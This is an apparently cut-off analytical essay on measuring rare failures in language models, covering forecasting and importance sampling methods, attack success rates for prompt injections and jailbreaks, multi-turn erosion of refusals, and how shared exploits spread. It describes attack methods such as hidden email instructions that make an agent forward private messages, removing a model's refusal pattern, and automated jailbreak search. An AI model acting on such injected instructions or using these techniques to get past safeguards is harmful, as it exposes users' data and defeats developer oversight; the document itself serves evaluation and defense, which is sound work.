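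A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku tested the shortcut by sampling at least 100 answers to each query and counting those that contained a key term. The forecasts were good there too, off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted when the worst query would fail more than half the time.

The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would take actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Here the "queries" were 100,000 sets of instructions that a business might give the model. The average error was only about 15%, but a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may not match what it would do in a real task.

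Jones and colleagues can also use the forecast to estimate the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This chance can be high even if no single query is very dangerous.

The main weakness is that only ten queries determine the line. In the example, if the worst query had an elicitation probability of about 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, and the tenth-worst stayed the same, the forecast for a million queries would fall from 1 in 15 to about 1 in 800. One unusually bad or good query in the test could easily make that difference. Jones and colleagues also never checked a forecast for more than 500,000 queries. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend the line over six powers of ten, and they tested at most about three.

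### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

To use the forecasting method with real answers instead of a fixed sentence, testers need to measure small elicitation probabilities without using much compute. Angell and colleagues do this with importance sampling. They make a less safe version of the model, sample from it, and correct for the difference between the two models.

1. Make the unsafe version. Angell and colleagues compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests to find the pattern associated with refusing, then partly remove that pattern while the model writes.
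2. Sample answers to a request from the unsafe version, and have a judge mark the harmful ones.
3. For each harmful answer, calculate how likely the original model was to write exactly that text, and divide by how likely the unsafe version was to write it. This ratio is the answer's weight.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of answers, including the harmless ones.

As a formula, for *k* sampled answers:

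estimated elicitation probability = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if answer xᵢ is harmful and 0 if it isn't, p(xᵢ) is the answer's probability under the original model, and q(xᵢ) is its probability under the unsafe version.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to a request once in 10,000 tries, and the unsafe version does so half the time. Testers who sample 1,000 answers from the original have about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If they sample 1,000 from the unsafe version, they get about 500 harmful answers. If the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each of these, each has a weight of 1/5,000, and the estimated failure rate is 500/5,000 divided by 1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

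In Angell and colleagues' tests, the method matched the results of brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and it helped most when failures were rare. The sycophancy and hallucination test used only 20 leading questions for each behavior, such as one testing whether the model agrees with the user that nine-to-five jobs are outdated. The judge scored each answer without comparing it with the answer to a neutral question, so it may have counted some honest agreement as sycophancy.

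Importance sampling goes wrong when the two versions fail in different ways. Suppose the original model also gives a harmful answer as a short story once in 1,000 tries, but the unsafe version does so only once in 100,000. Testers who sample 1,000 answers from the unsafe version have a 99% chance of seeing no stories. They would report a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000, when the true rate is 11 times as high. In the other 1% of cases, a single story would have a weight of 100 and push the estimate to about 10%. Over many repetitions the estimates would average out to the true rate, but almost every one would be badly wrong.

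Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the unsafe version close to the original. They can blend the two models' probabilities for each token, or have the unsafe version write only the opening of an answer and the original finish it. They try several settings on 10% of the requests and keep the one that should give the most stable estimates.

Even so, they could check their estimates only against brute-force samples of 10,000 answers, which provide little evidence about anything much rarer than 1 in 10,000. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion. I would read a figure that low as "too rare to measure" rather than as accurate to within a factor of ten.

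An accurate estimate for one request may also be a poor guide to a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 innocent rewordings of each request. For Qwen2.5-7B, the elicitation probability was 1 in 5,000 for a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 45% for the worst rewording. A test set with only the original wording would miss the higher rate.

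They then used the estimates from 30% of the rewordings to predict how dangerous the worst of the remaining 70% would be, and the predictions were accurate. This was a fairly easy test because they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request would have had versions in both groups. It would be harder to predict how dangerous rewordings of a new kind of request would be.

Outside assessors usually can't use this method on commercial models, because it requires changing the model's internal activity. Developers could run it themselves or give assessors access. Angell and colleagues tested only single exchanges with models that don't reason before answering, though they describe how to extend the method to longer conversations and reasoning models.

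More recently, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the need for an unsafe version by sampling only from the original model. They pause partway through the answers and spend more of the remaining budget on those that seem to be heading toward a failure. In methods of this type, if testers continue one partial answer in ten ways, each continuation counts for a tenth as much, so the extra sampling doesn't inflate the estimate. Using only one model avoids the mismatch between two, but testers could still miss failures that don't look dangerous until the end.

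*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a related idea to the model's internal activity instead of its text.

### Searching for the inputs that fail

Kim and colleagues study failures that are rare because few inputs cause them. They turned nine school math problems into templates in which the names and numbers vary, which gave about 100,000 versions of each. They tested three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered a problem several times, and a trial counted as a failure if the majority answer was wrong.

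On some templates, a single value caused most of the failures.

| Model | Value that caused most failures | Share of failures on that template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | The number 1 in a ratio of sugar to water | 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b | The fraction 2/7 | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | The number 35 in a problem about area | 81% |

The models repeated the same mistakes. When the ratio of teaspoons of sugar to cups of water ended in 1, Qwen tended to convert cups into teaspoons, which the problem didn't require. In one failure, gpt-oss calculated that two-sevenths of 84 was 12 instead of 24.

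Kim and colleagues use this pattern to find failures faster. They start by choosing every value equally often and see which problems the model gets wrong. In the next round, they choose the values that appeared in failures more often, and they repeat this for ten rounds. Then they estimate the overall failure rate with the same kind of weighting as Angell and colleagues. If they choose a problem 50 times as often as it would come up by chance, a failure on it counts for one-fiftieth as much. They also keep choosing some problems at random, in case the search misses other failures.

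At best, this method matched the precision of random testing with 156 times fewer trials, for Gemini on one template with 16 votes per problem. With four votes on the same template, it needed almost as many trials as random testing (a 1.06-fold reduction). Across the 17 combinations of model and template with the most votes, the median reduction was only about fivefold under the same search settings, and one combination had no reduction.

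Voting helps the search because it removes random mistakes and leaves the consistent ones. But most chatbot users get only one answer, so the failures they see include random mistakes. Kim and colleagues say their method may work less well without voting, or when a model's failures are spread over many kinds of input.

The search also needs some failures to start with. If a round has none, the next round uses the same mix of problems. The largest round Kim and colleagues used had 100,000 random problems. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a round of that size would have no failures about 37% of the time. Where they saw no failures in a million trials, they could report only an ordinary upper bound of 5.3 in a million.

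The method can distinguish models that look equally good on an ordinary test. On one template, both gpt-oss and Qwen were right more than 99.9% of the time, but Qwen failed 2.4 times as often (0.061% against 0.025%). The method also doesn't require access to a model's internals, so outside assessors could use it on commercial models.

This search method would be harder to use for safety behaviors than for math problems. A math template has a short list of values to vary and a known correct answer. For refusals, testers would have to choose which features to vary, such as the topic, the reason the user gives and the language, and the search can only find patterns in those features.

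### What clustering does to an average

Safety failures seem to cluster too. In an exploratory analysis, *The Instability of Safety* classed 89% of copyright requests as highly unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. Models may be less consistent about copyright because reproducing a text is less obviously harmful.

Suppose a model fails on one request in 1,000 overall, and one kind of request makes up 5% of use but causes 82% of the failures. The model then fails on about one in 61 requests of that kind and one in 5,300 of the others. The average gives the right total number of failures, but it is a poor guide to how often almost any individual user will see one. Someone who makes only the dangerous kind of request will see failures about 16 times as often as the average suggests.

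The average failure rate can also change quickly even if the model doesn't. If the dangerous kind of request grows from 5% to 10% of use, perhaps because the model becomes popular in a new profession, the average rises to about one in 550. An assessor who reports an average should therefore also report the failure rate for each major kind of request and how common each kind was at the time.

Clustering helps developers, since fixing that one kind of request would cut the overall failure rate to about one in 5,600. Kim and colleagues suggest making such repairs by training the model on the inputs their search finds. But the developer would have to check that the repair worked on the whole cluster and not just on the training examples.

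An average failure rate is especially hard to measure when the clusters are rare. In the earlier forecasting example, the average is about 1.3 in a million if the line continues as predicted. About 90% of that comes from queries so unusual that they make up less than a thousandth of use. A test of 1,000 queries would include about one of them, so it would usually give an average several times too low, even if testers measured every query's elicitation probability perfectly. The model would meet the weapons target of 2.7 in a million, but only if the untested part of the line is about right.

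### Limits the methods share

All three methods need a known distribution of inputs. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and Kim and colleagues treat every version of a math problem as equally likely. Developers can get closer to real use by sampling from past conversations, but people keep finding new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast as new queries arrive during deployment, which would help a developer notice if use was becoming more dangerous.

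The methods also depend on the judge. Taking fewer samples makes it more practical to have people check the flagged answers, but no amount of sampling or weighting corrects a judge that uses the wrong definition of failure. If the judge misses every harmful answer written as a story, the estimate will exclude them all, however precise it looks.

Given these limits, a high forecast is more useful than a low one. A forecast that a deployment will probably include a query that fails 7% of the time gives the developer good reason to look for that query before release. A low forecast is weaker evidence of safety, because the test may have missed the worst kind of query. An assessor can make a low forecast more convincing by forecasting the result of a test ten times as large and then running that test.

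None of the three methods accounts for people who adapt to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues wrote their dangerous queries in advance and didn't change them. A real attacker who gets a refusal can reword the request, and the 25 rewordings that raised the failure rate on one question from 1 in 5,000 to 45% weren't written to get past the model's safeguards.

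## Measuring failure when attackers try repeatedly

To measure a model's resistance to attack, testers count how many attempts, or how much time, an attacker needs to make it fail.

Most published results cover jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and prompt injections, in which someone else hides instructions in material the model will read while working for the user. For example, an email that an agent has to summarize might contain hidden instructions to forward the user's private messages to a stranger. The user may never notice, because the summary can look normal.

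An attack success rate can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of targets that an attacker succeeds against within a stated number of attempts. That number is the attacker's attempt budget, though testers can also set the budget in hours or money.

### Success after k attempts

If each attempt works with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is:

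success after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of working at least once in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and over 99% in 500. When the success rate per attempt, *p*, is small, an attacker needs about 0.7/*p* attempts for an even chance of success. A defense that halves *p* therefore only doubles the number of attempts needed, which may not matter much to someone who has automated the attack.

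The table compares this formula with published prompt injection results. The Opus 4.6 figures come from Anthropic's card for that model, the Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the rest come from Anthropic's card for Opus 5.

| Model and test | Success at one attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
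| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Agent Red Teaming benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, same benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, same benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula's prediction is too high every time. Rounding doesn't explain the gap for Opus 5, since the formula would still predict at least 2.2% for any rate that rounds to 0.2%. The Opus 4.5 row is the least certain, because Anthropic later corrected grading errors in that benchmark and dropped attacks that come directly from the user. Its revised figure for Opus 4.5 was 16.5% after 100 attempts.

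The formula overestimates the attacker's success because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Opus 4.6's 78.6% means the attacker succeeded in 11 of 14 scenarios. If each attempt had a 17.8% chance of success in every scenario, the attacker would have succeeded in about 98% of them within 20 attempts. But in three scenarios, all 200 attempts failed. If those three are impossible to break, the average success rate in the other 11 is about 23% per attempt.

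Opus 5's results in the same kind of test are even more uneven. With extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons before it acts, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All the successes were in one of the 14 scenarios, where about one attempt in 13 succeeded. None of the 2,600 attempts in the other 13 scenarios did. The average of about one success in 187 attempts therefore doesn't describe any scenario well.

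The single-attempt failure rate can be the same for a model that is slightly weak everywhere and one that is very weak in a few places. For example, if every attack on Model A has a 1% chance of working, while Model B always fails on 1% of targets and never on the others, both models have a 1% failure rate averaged across targets.

| Attempts per target | Share of Model A's targets broken | Share of Model B's targets broken |
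|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 500 | 99% | 1% |

Model B is much safer if the attacker wants a particular target, and its developer might be able to find and fix the weak 1% of targets. But an attacker who would accept any target needs to find only one that is weak.

OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra against automated attackers that converse with the model and adjust their strategy as they go. It then plots a curve of the model's success rate for different numbers of attempts. For *n* attempts, the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n*. OpenAI reports that Astra did better on this test than its earlier models. A curve is more useful than a single rate because readers can look up the result for the number of attempts they are worried about.

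Safeguards can also look more effective when measured over one attempt than over many. Extra safeguards cut the attacker's single-attempt success rate against Opus 4.6 by nearly half, from 17.8% to 9.7%, but they reduced the number of scenarios broken after 200 attempts only from 11 to 8.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

A fixed test replays a list of known attacks, while an adaptive attacker changes the attack based on how the model responds. Fixed tests are easy to run, and they let testers use the same attacks on two models. But they tend to make a new defense look stronger than it is, because the developer may have trained the model on similar attacks and the attacks can't adapt to the defense.

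Anthropic's computer-use tests show that the measured failure rate depends heavily on the attacker's strength. The tests use Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. The first version never succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, so Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger one. The stronger version succeeded against the same model in 78.6% of the scenarios within 200 attempts.

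Changing the attacker also changed how the models compared. Without extended thinking, the old attacker broke 28.6% of scenarios for Opus 4.5 and 7.1% for Opus 4.6, a fourfold difference. The stronger attacker broke 85.7% for both. Opus 4.6 was still harder to break on a single attempt (20.0%, against 35.4% for Opus 4.5), but this improvement wasn't enough to stop an attacker who could keep trying.

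Even very good attacks go out of date. The Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark in the first table has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The attacks come from a competition in which people tried to hijack leading models, and Gray Swan's partners chose ones that worked on several models. This makes the test harder than a random sample would, but nobody designed the attacks against Opus 5. Anthropic warns that the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro aren't comparable because people attacked it in the competition. The attacks therefore had an advantage against Gemini that they didn't have against newer models.

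Some adaptive tests have a milder version of this problem. For Opus 5's coding test, Shade practiced on earlier models and then attacked Opus 5 in the same 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 and 7.03% against Opus 4.8, both with extended thinking. Opus 5 is probably much more robust, but an attacker that had practiced on Opus 5 itself might have succeeded more often.

Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harder than real attacks in other ways. The attacker in the tests knows the scenario and gets many attempts, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how a company has set up its agent and risks detection with every try. This argument is reasonable for prompt injection but weaker for jailbreaks, because a user attempting a jailbreak can see the model's replies and start as many new conversations as the company allows.

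### GPT-6 Astra and its competitors

OpenAI tests and trains its models with its own automated attacker, described in *GPT-Red* (2026), to find and fix weaknesses before release. In these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of indirect prompt injections, which are hidden in outside material such as web pages. That share rose to 99.79% for Astra.

Astra resisted 99.99% of attacks in tests of the instruction hierarchy, the rule that instructions from OpenAI and the software developer take priority over the user's. In these attacks, a user tries to override those instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 was already much better at resisting direct attacks than ones that arrive through tools and outside content.

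Astra's failure rate on indirect injections is 0.21%, about one-eighteenth of Sol's 3.77%. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, an attacker would need about 18 attempts for an even chance of success against Sol and about 330 against Astra. This is a large improvement, but 330 attempts isn't many for an automated attacker.

OpenAI also used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra, so the model may be better at resisting this attacker than other attackers. OpenAI checks for this in its jailbreak tests by taking half of the prompts in each fixed set from an attacker that it didn't use to generate training data. Its tests of longer conversations also used different attackers from the ones used in training.

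In Gray Swan's independent test, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts per scenario 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against Sol. A failure rate of 0.21% per attempt would give only 3.1% after 15 independent attempts. The two results don't contradict each other, because the attacks were different, but Gray Swan's is probably a better guide to how Astra handles attacks that OpenAI didn't write.

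Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% can't be compared directly because they come from different versions of Gray Swan's benchmark. Both versions allowed 15 attempts, but OpenAI's had 1,810 attacks and Anthropic's had 1,130. Sol was in both tests, and its rate was 27.0% in OpenAI's and 20.0% in Anthropic's. Astra also had its safeguards switched on, whereas Anthropic tested Opus 5 without extra ones. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's and Astra's was about a third, so Opus 5 may well be harder to hijack, but confirming that would require testing both models on the same attacks.

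Gray Swan has since started publishing such comparisons itself, in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the December 2026 results showed that attackers hijacked Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the worst at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that switched from Argon to Nemotron without adding its own protections would face about 40 times the risk of hijacking, as measured by this test.

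These low rates may rise even if the models stay the same. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned that attackers are becoming more sophisticated. Any report of the 2.3% rate should therefore include the date of the test and describe the attackers.

### Zero successes in the browser

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic tested Opus 5 against professional red-teamers' attacks in 129 browser scenarios, allowing ten attempts in each. None of the attacks worked when Anthropic switched on auto mode, its strongest combination of safeguards.

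Without the safeguards, attackers broke 11 of the 129 scenarios for Opus 5 with extended thinking and 71 for Claude Mythos 5, but they broke none for either model once the safeguards were in place. Auto mode checks incoming material for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both checks.

The result is good evidence that auto mode stops this collection of attacks. But by the rule of three, zero failures in 129 scenarios is compatible with attackers breaking up to 2.3% of similar scenarios within ten attempts. The 1,290 attempts don't make the bound much tighter, because attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. The result would also be a weaker guide to what a determined attacker could do if the red-teamers had no chance to develop attacks against auto mode itself. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it was still setting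 up the bug bounty in which outsiders would attack the new model directly.

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. A clean result in 129 browser scenarios doesn't contradict this, since an attacker may be able to reach the same model another way. VentureBeat points out that attack success rates for Opus 4.8 differed greatly between products. With extended thinking and no extra safeguards, 7% of attempts worked in coding and 31.5% in the browser. A company that uses a model in both places should plan around the higher rate, because the attacker can choose where to hide the instructions.

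### Automated jailbreaks of Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), an independent study of Anthropic's models, measured how much better jailbreaks work when the attacks are adaptive. The study first attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests, then added Fable 5.1 some months later. Another language model wrote the adaptive attacks without help from a human expert.

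The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded. Fixed disguises apply the same transformation to every request. In persuasion, the attacker rewrites the request once, without seeing a reply. In repeated rewriting, the attacker reads each refusal and tries again. In a tree search, the attacker explores several lines of attack and drops the unpromising ones.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
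|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| One-time persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting | 7.66% | 4.70% (incomplete) | Not run |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Testing Opus 4.8 only with fixed disguises would have given a success rate one-fiftieth of the rate for tree search. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because a tree search counts as one attempt however many prompts it sends, while each disguised prompt counts separately. Franco tried six disguises per request. Even if all 80 successful disguised prompts against Opus 4.8 were for different requests, the disguises worked on only about 1% of requests, so tree search was at least eight times as effective per request.

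The adaptive attacks usually succeeded within the first one or two rewrites, and more rewriting helped little. This fits the uneven prompt injection results, in which some targets failed quickly and others resisted hundreds of attempts. An average can also be much lower than the rate for a particular topic. Persuasion worked on 7.63% of all requests to Fable 5.1 but on 45.6% of those about psychological manipulation.

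Franco checked successes unusually carefully. A model scored the replies during each attack, then a panel of five models from different companies judged every apparent success again, and at least four had to agree. The panel was necessary because an attacker that keeps rewriting a request until the scorer flags a success will tend to find the scorer's mistakes as well as the model's. When this method was used on Opus 4.8, the study's percentages imply that the first scorer flagged about half of the 4,346 attempts as successes, but the panel confirmed only 7.7%.

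The panel reviewed only the replies the first scorer had flagged as harmful, so it could remove false alarms but couldn't find failures the scorer had missed.

Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under tree search came mostly from answering less often. It replied to 56% of the attempts, while Opus 4.8 replied to 91%. When the models replied, the attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate (9.7% and 10.1%). Declining to reply does protect against dangerous requests, though it may come with more over-refusal. But under persuasion, Fable 5 was much more robust even when it replied.

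Fable 5.1 looks worse than Fable 5, but Franco tested it with a newer attacker model, so a stronger attacker may explain some of the difference. The requests range from copyright infringement and financial advice to malware, so a success in this study is often much less serious than the universal jailbreaks that Anthropic's testers look for.

### Persistence within one conversation

An attacker can also keep trying in the same conversation. These attempts are even less independent, because each response depends on everything that came before, including any concessions the model has already made.

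In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured this on three open models. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one harmful goal, either specialized medical advice or information about building a weapon. They generated two versions of every message in the short conversations, which gave 2,048 possible paths up to the model's sixth reply, and repeated this ten times. They also ran 2,500 long conversations for each model and goal, up to the model's 51st reply. The table shows the share of replies that an automated judge labeled safe.

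| Model and goal | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapon | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapon | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapon | 100% | 52% | 36% |

If every reply had the same chance of being unsafe, each row would stay roughly flat. On the weapon request, all three models had a perfect score on the first reply, so the formula for *k* attempts would predict no failures at any length of conversation. But by the sixth reply, between 39% and 48% of replies were unsafe. The formula overestimates an attacker's success when some targets are harder than others, but it can badly underestimate that success when each attempt makes the next one easier.

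As the conversations went on, the models' replies kept getting worse even though the judge generally labeled more of the user's messages safe, so the decline wasn't simply due to the user becoming more aggressive. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions stay in the conversation and make further ones more likely. They caution that an innocent-looking message can still serve a harmful goal.

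This small study used only two harmful goals and one automated judge, and no person checked the labels. The models are also much less capable than Astra or Opus 5, so the percentages may not carry over. But larger models have the problem too. Opus 5, for example, did worse in long child-safety conversations. The Frontier Hazard Tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, iAfrica reports.

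One possible defense is to end a conversation, or clear its history, after several attempts to get harmful help. In Shnaidman's sycophancy experiments, deleting the earlier messages restored the models' original behavior, which makes this defense look promising. But an attacker may also be able to choose which parts of the history to keep. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, an automated attacker gets up to 400 calls to Opus 5, sees when a safeguard blocks it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Anthropic reports that the attacker's success rate is very low even under these conditions.

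### Time and effort

Counting attempts works well for automated attacks but less well for human experts, who may spend an hour thinking before they type anything. A more natural measure for experts is the time they take to find a successful attack.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes universal jailbreaks for every system the institute tested. But the time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. Measuring only whether the experts eventually succeeded would give a 100% success rate for both models and miss the roughly 40-fold increase in the time they needed. Still, seven hours is less than a day's work, so the second model would not stop a determined expert.

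More recent tests suggest that finding a universal jailbreak can now take much longer, though the testers and the type of misuse were different. Anthropic hired outside companies to attack Opus 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one of the harmful tasks, using prompts written specifically for that task, but found no new universal jailbreak. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none of the tasks. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 150 attempts at each task and also completed none.

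The rule of three applies to hours as well as trials, if testers are equally likely to find a jailbreak in every hour. If they find none in 100 hours, the rate could still be as high as three per 100 hours, or an average of one every 33 hours.

Showing that a model can resist a well-funded group takes far more testing. To show with 95% confidence that a team with 1,000 hours to spend has no more than a 5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, a developer would need about 58,000 hours of testing without a success, or 28 people working full time for a year. The calculation assumes that the attackers are no better than the testers, so one attacker with a new idea could make it irrelevant.

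Time is also hard to compare between tests. Experts are usually faster when they know the safeguards, and people are usually faster with an automated assistant. Franco's attacks needed almost no expert time. A time to jailbreak should therefore be reported with who the testers were, what tools and access they had, and what they had to achieve. The hours of testers who gave up should count too, because averaging only the successful searches would make a strong defense look weaker than it is.

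In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, encountered the difference between ordinary failures and deliberate attacks. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler and colleagues had a language model continue short pieces of fiction and tried to stop it from ever describing an injury. A second model, a classifier, scored each continuation so the system could reject any that looked risky. Without the classifier, about 2.4% of continuations described an injury. With a strict cutoff, this fell to about 0.003%, or 1 in 33,000, close to the lowest rate they could measure.

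Ziegler and colleagues also paid people to write passages that would fool the classifier, then trained it on the successful ones. Before this training, attackers took an average of 13 minutes to find a new successful passage with an assistive tool and 20 minutes without it. Afterward, they took 26 minutes with the tool and 44 without it. The failure rate on ordinary text did not measurably change.

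The classifier therefore had more than four nines of reliability on ordinary text, but a contractor could defeat it in less than an hour. If Redwood had reported only the ordinary failure rate, the extra training would have looked useless, even though it doubled the work an attacker had to do. Reporting only the time an attack took would have hidden how rare ordinary failures already were. Redwood had hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never failed, and later acknowledged that it had fallen well short.

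## What a failure rate means when one exploit can be copied

Suppose 1,000 people a day want a model to write something harmful, and each of them tries once. If the model fails once in 10,000 such requests, somebody succeeds about once every ten days. Then one person finds a wording that works 90% of the time and posts it online, and 300 people a day use it. If the developer takes five days to patch the model, those people will get about 1,350 harmful answers, as many as the original failure rate would produce in 37 years.

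A developer who reran the original test during those five days would still measure a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000, because none of the test requests use the new wording. The rate across all traffic might not look alarming either. A service that gives 270 harmful answers in a billion exchanges a day still has a success rate above six nines (99.9999%).

The main argument against relying on an average failure rate when people seek out failures is that an attacker picks an input that works instead of drawing one from ordinary use. After one person finds an exploit, meaning an input or technique that reliably produces a failure, everyone else can copy it instead of searching for their own.

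### What determines the damage

The damage from one exploit is roughly:

harmful answers = people using the exploit each day × its success rate × days until a patch works

The ordinary failure rate isn't in this formula. The table shows how the total changes when other things do.

| Case | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Original case | 1,350 |
| Ordinary failure rate is ten times lower | 1,350 |
| Developer patches the model after one day | 270 |
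| Exploit also works on three other models, each with as many people using it | 5,400 |
| Ten people keep the exploit private and each use it once a day for 300 days | 2,700 |

In the last case, far fewer people know about the exploit, but it does twice as much damage as in the original case because the developer doesn't learn of it for most of a year.

Patching quickly matters even more if an exploit is still spreading. If ten people use it on the first day and the number doubles daily, they get about 280 harmful answers in five days and 9,200 in ten, so taking twice as long to patch the model leads to about 33 times as many harmful answers.

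How often exploits are published depends on how hard they are to find. Suppose people who would publish an exploit spend 1,000 hours a year looking, and finding one takes 250 hours on average. They would publish four a year, which in the original case would lead to 5,400 harmful answers, compared with about 37 from ordinary failures. Making exploits ten times harder to find would prevent about 4,900 harmful answers a year, while making ordinary failures ten times rarer would prevent about 33.

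### How exploits spread

People were copying jailbreaks within months of ChatGPT's release. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website that collected universal jailbreaks from early 2023 until 2024. Users submitted prompts and voted on whether they worked, and the site listed the most popular first. To use one, a newcomer only had to add a harmful request.

According to *Do Anything Now* (2023), jailbreak prompts generally started on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later, so a developer that watched only websites would have lost that time to respond. Some Discord users asked others not to post their prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Exploits may well spread faster now.

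Blocking the exact text of a published jailbreak often doesn't stop the underlying trick from working. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expected word-for-word copies of public prompts to work poorly because developers patch them. They rewrote the prompts but kept the underlying tricks, and many of the rewritten prompts still worked on current models. Some tricks worked on several models and others on only one or two.

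### The price of finding one

Timm and colleagues also estimated what it costs to find a universal jailbreak. They work at FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit that tests models for several developers. They broke public jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, such as giving the model a persona or encoding the request, and combined these at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer then put together another 500. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as explosives or hacking. The table shows the results from July 2026.

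| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 attacks by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

These prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), adds that the prices measure how hard an attack is to find rather than what anyone would pay for it.

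If none of 1,000 random attacks is a universal jailbreak, then by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of all possible combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. There are more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 could work. The automated judge also missed 33% of the real jailbreaks in biology. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, below the 75% cutoff.

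The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Somebody has since found a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. (Gleave runs FAR.AI.)

A high search cost also protects less well when attackers share exploits. A lone attacker may be unable to afford a $14,000 search. But if people use the resulting exploit 1,500 times before the patch, as in the worked case, the search costs less than $10 per use.

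### Is 99% a failing grade?

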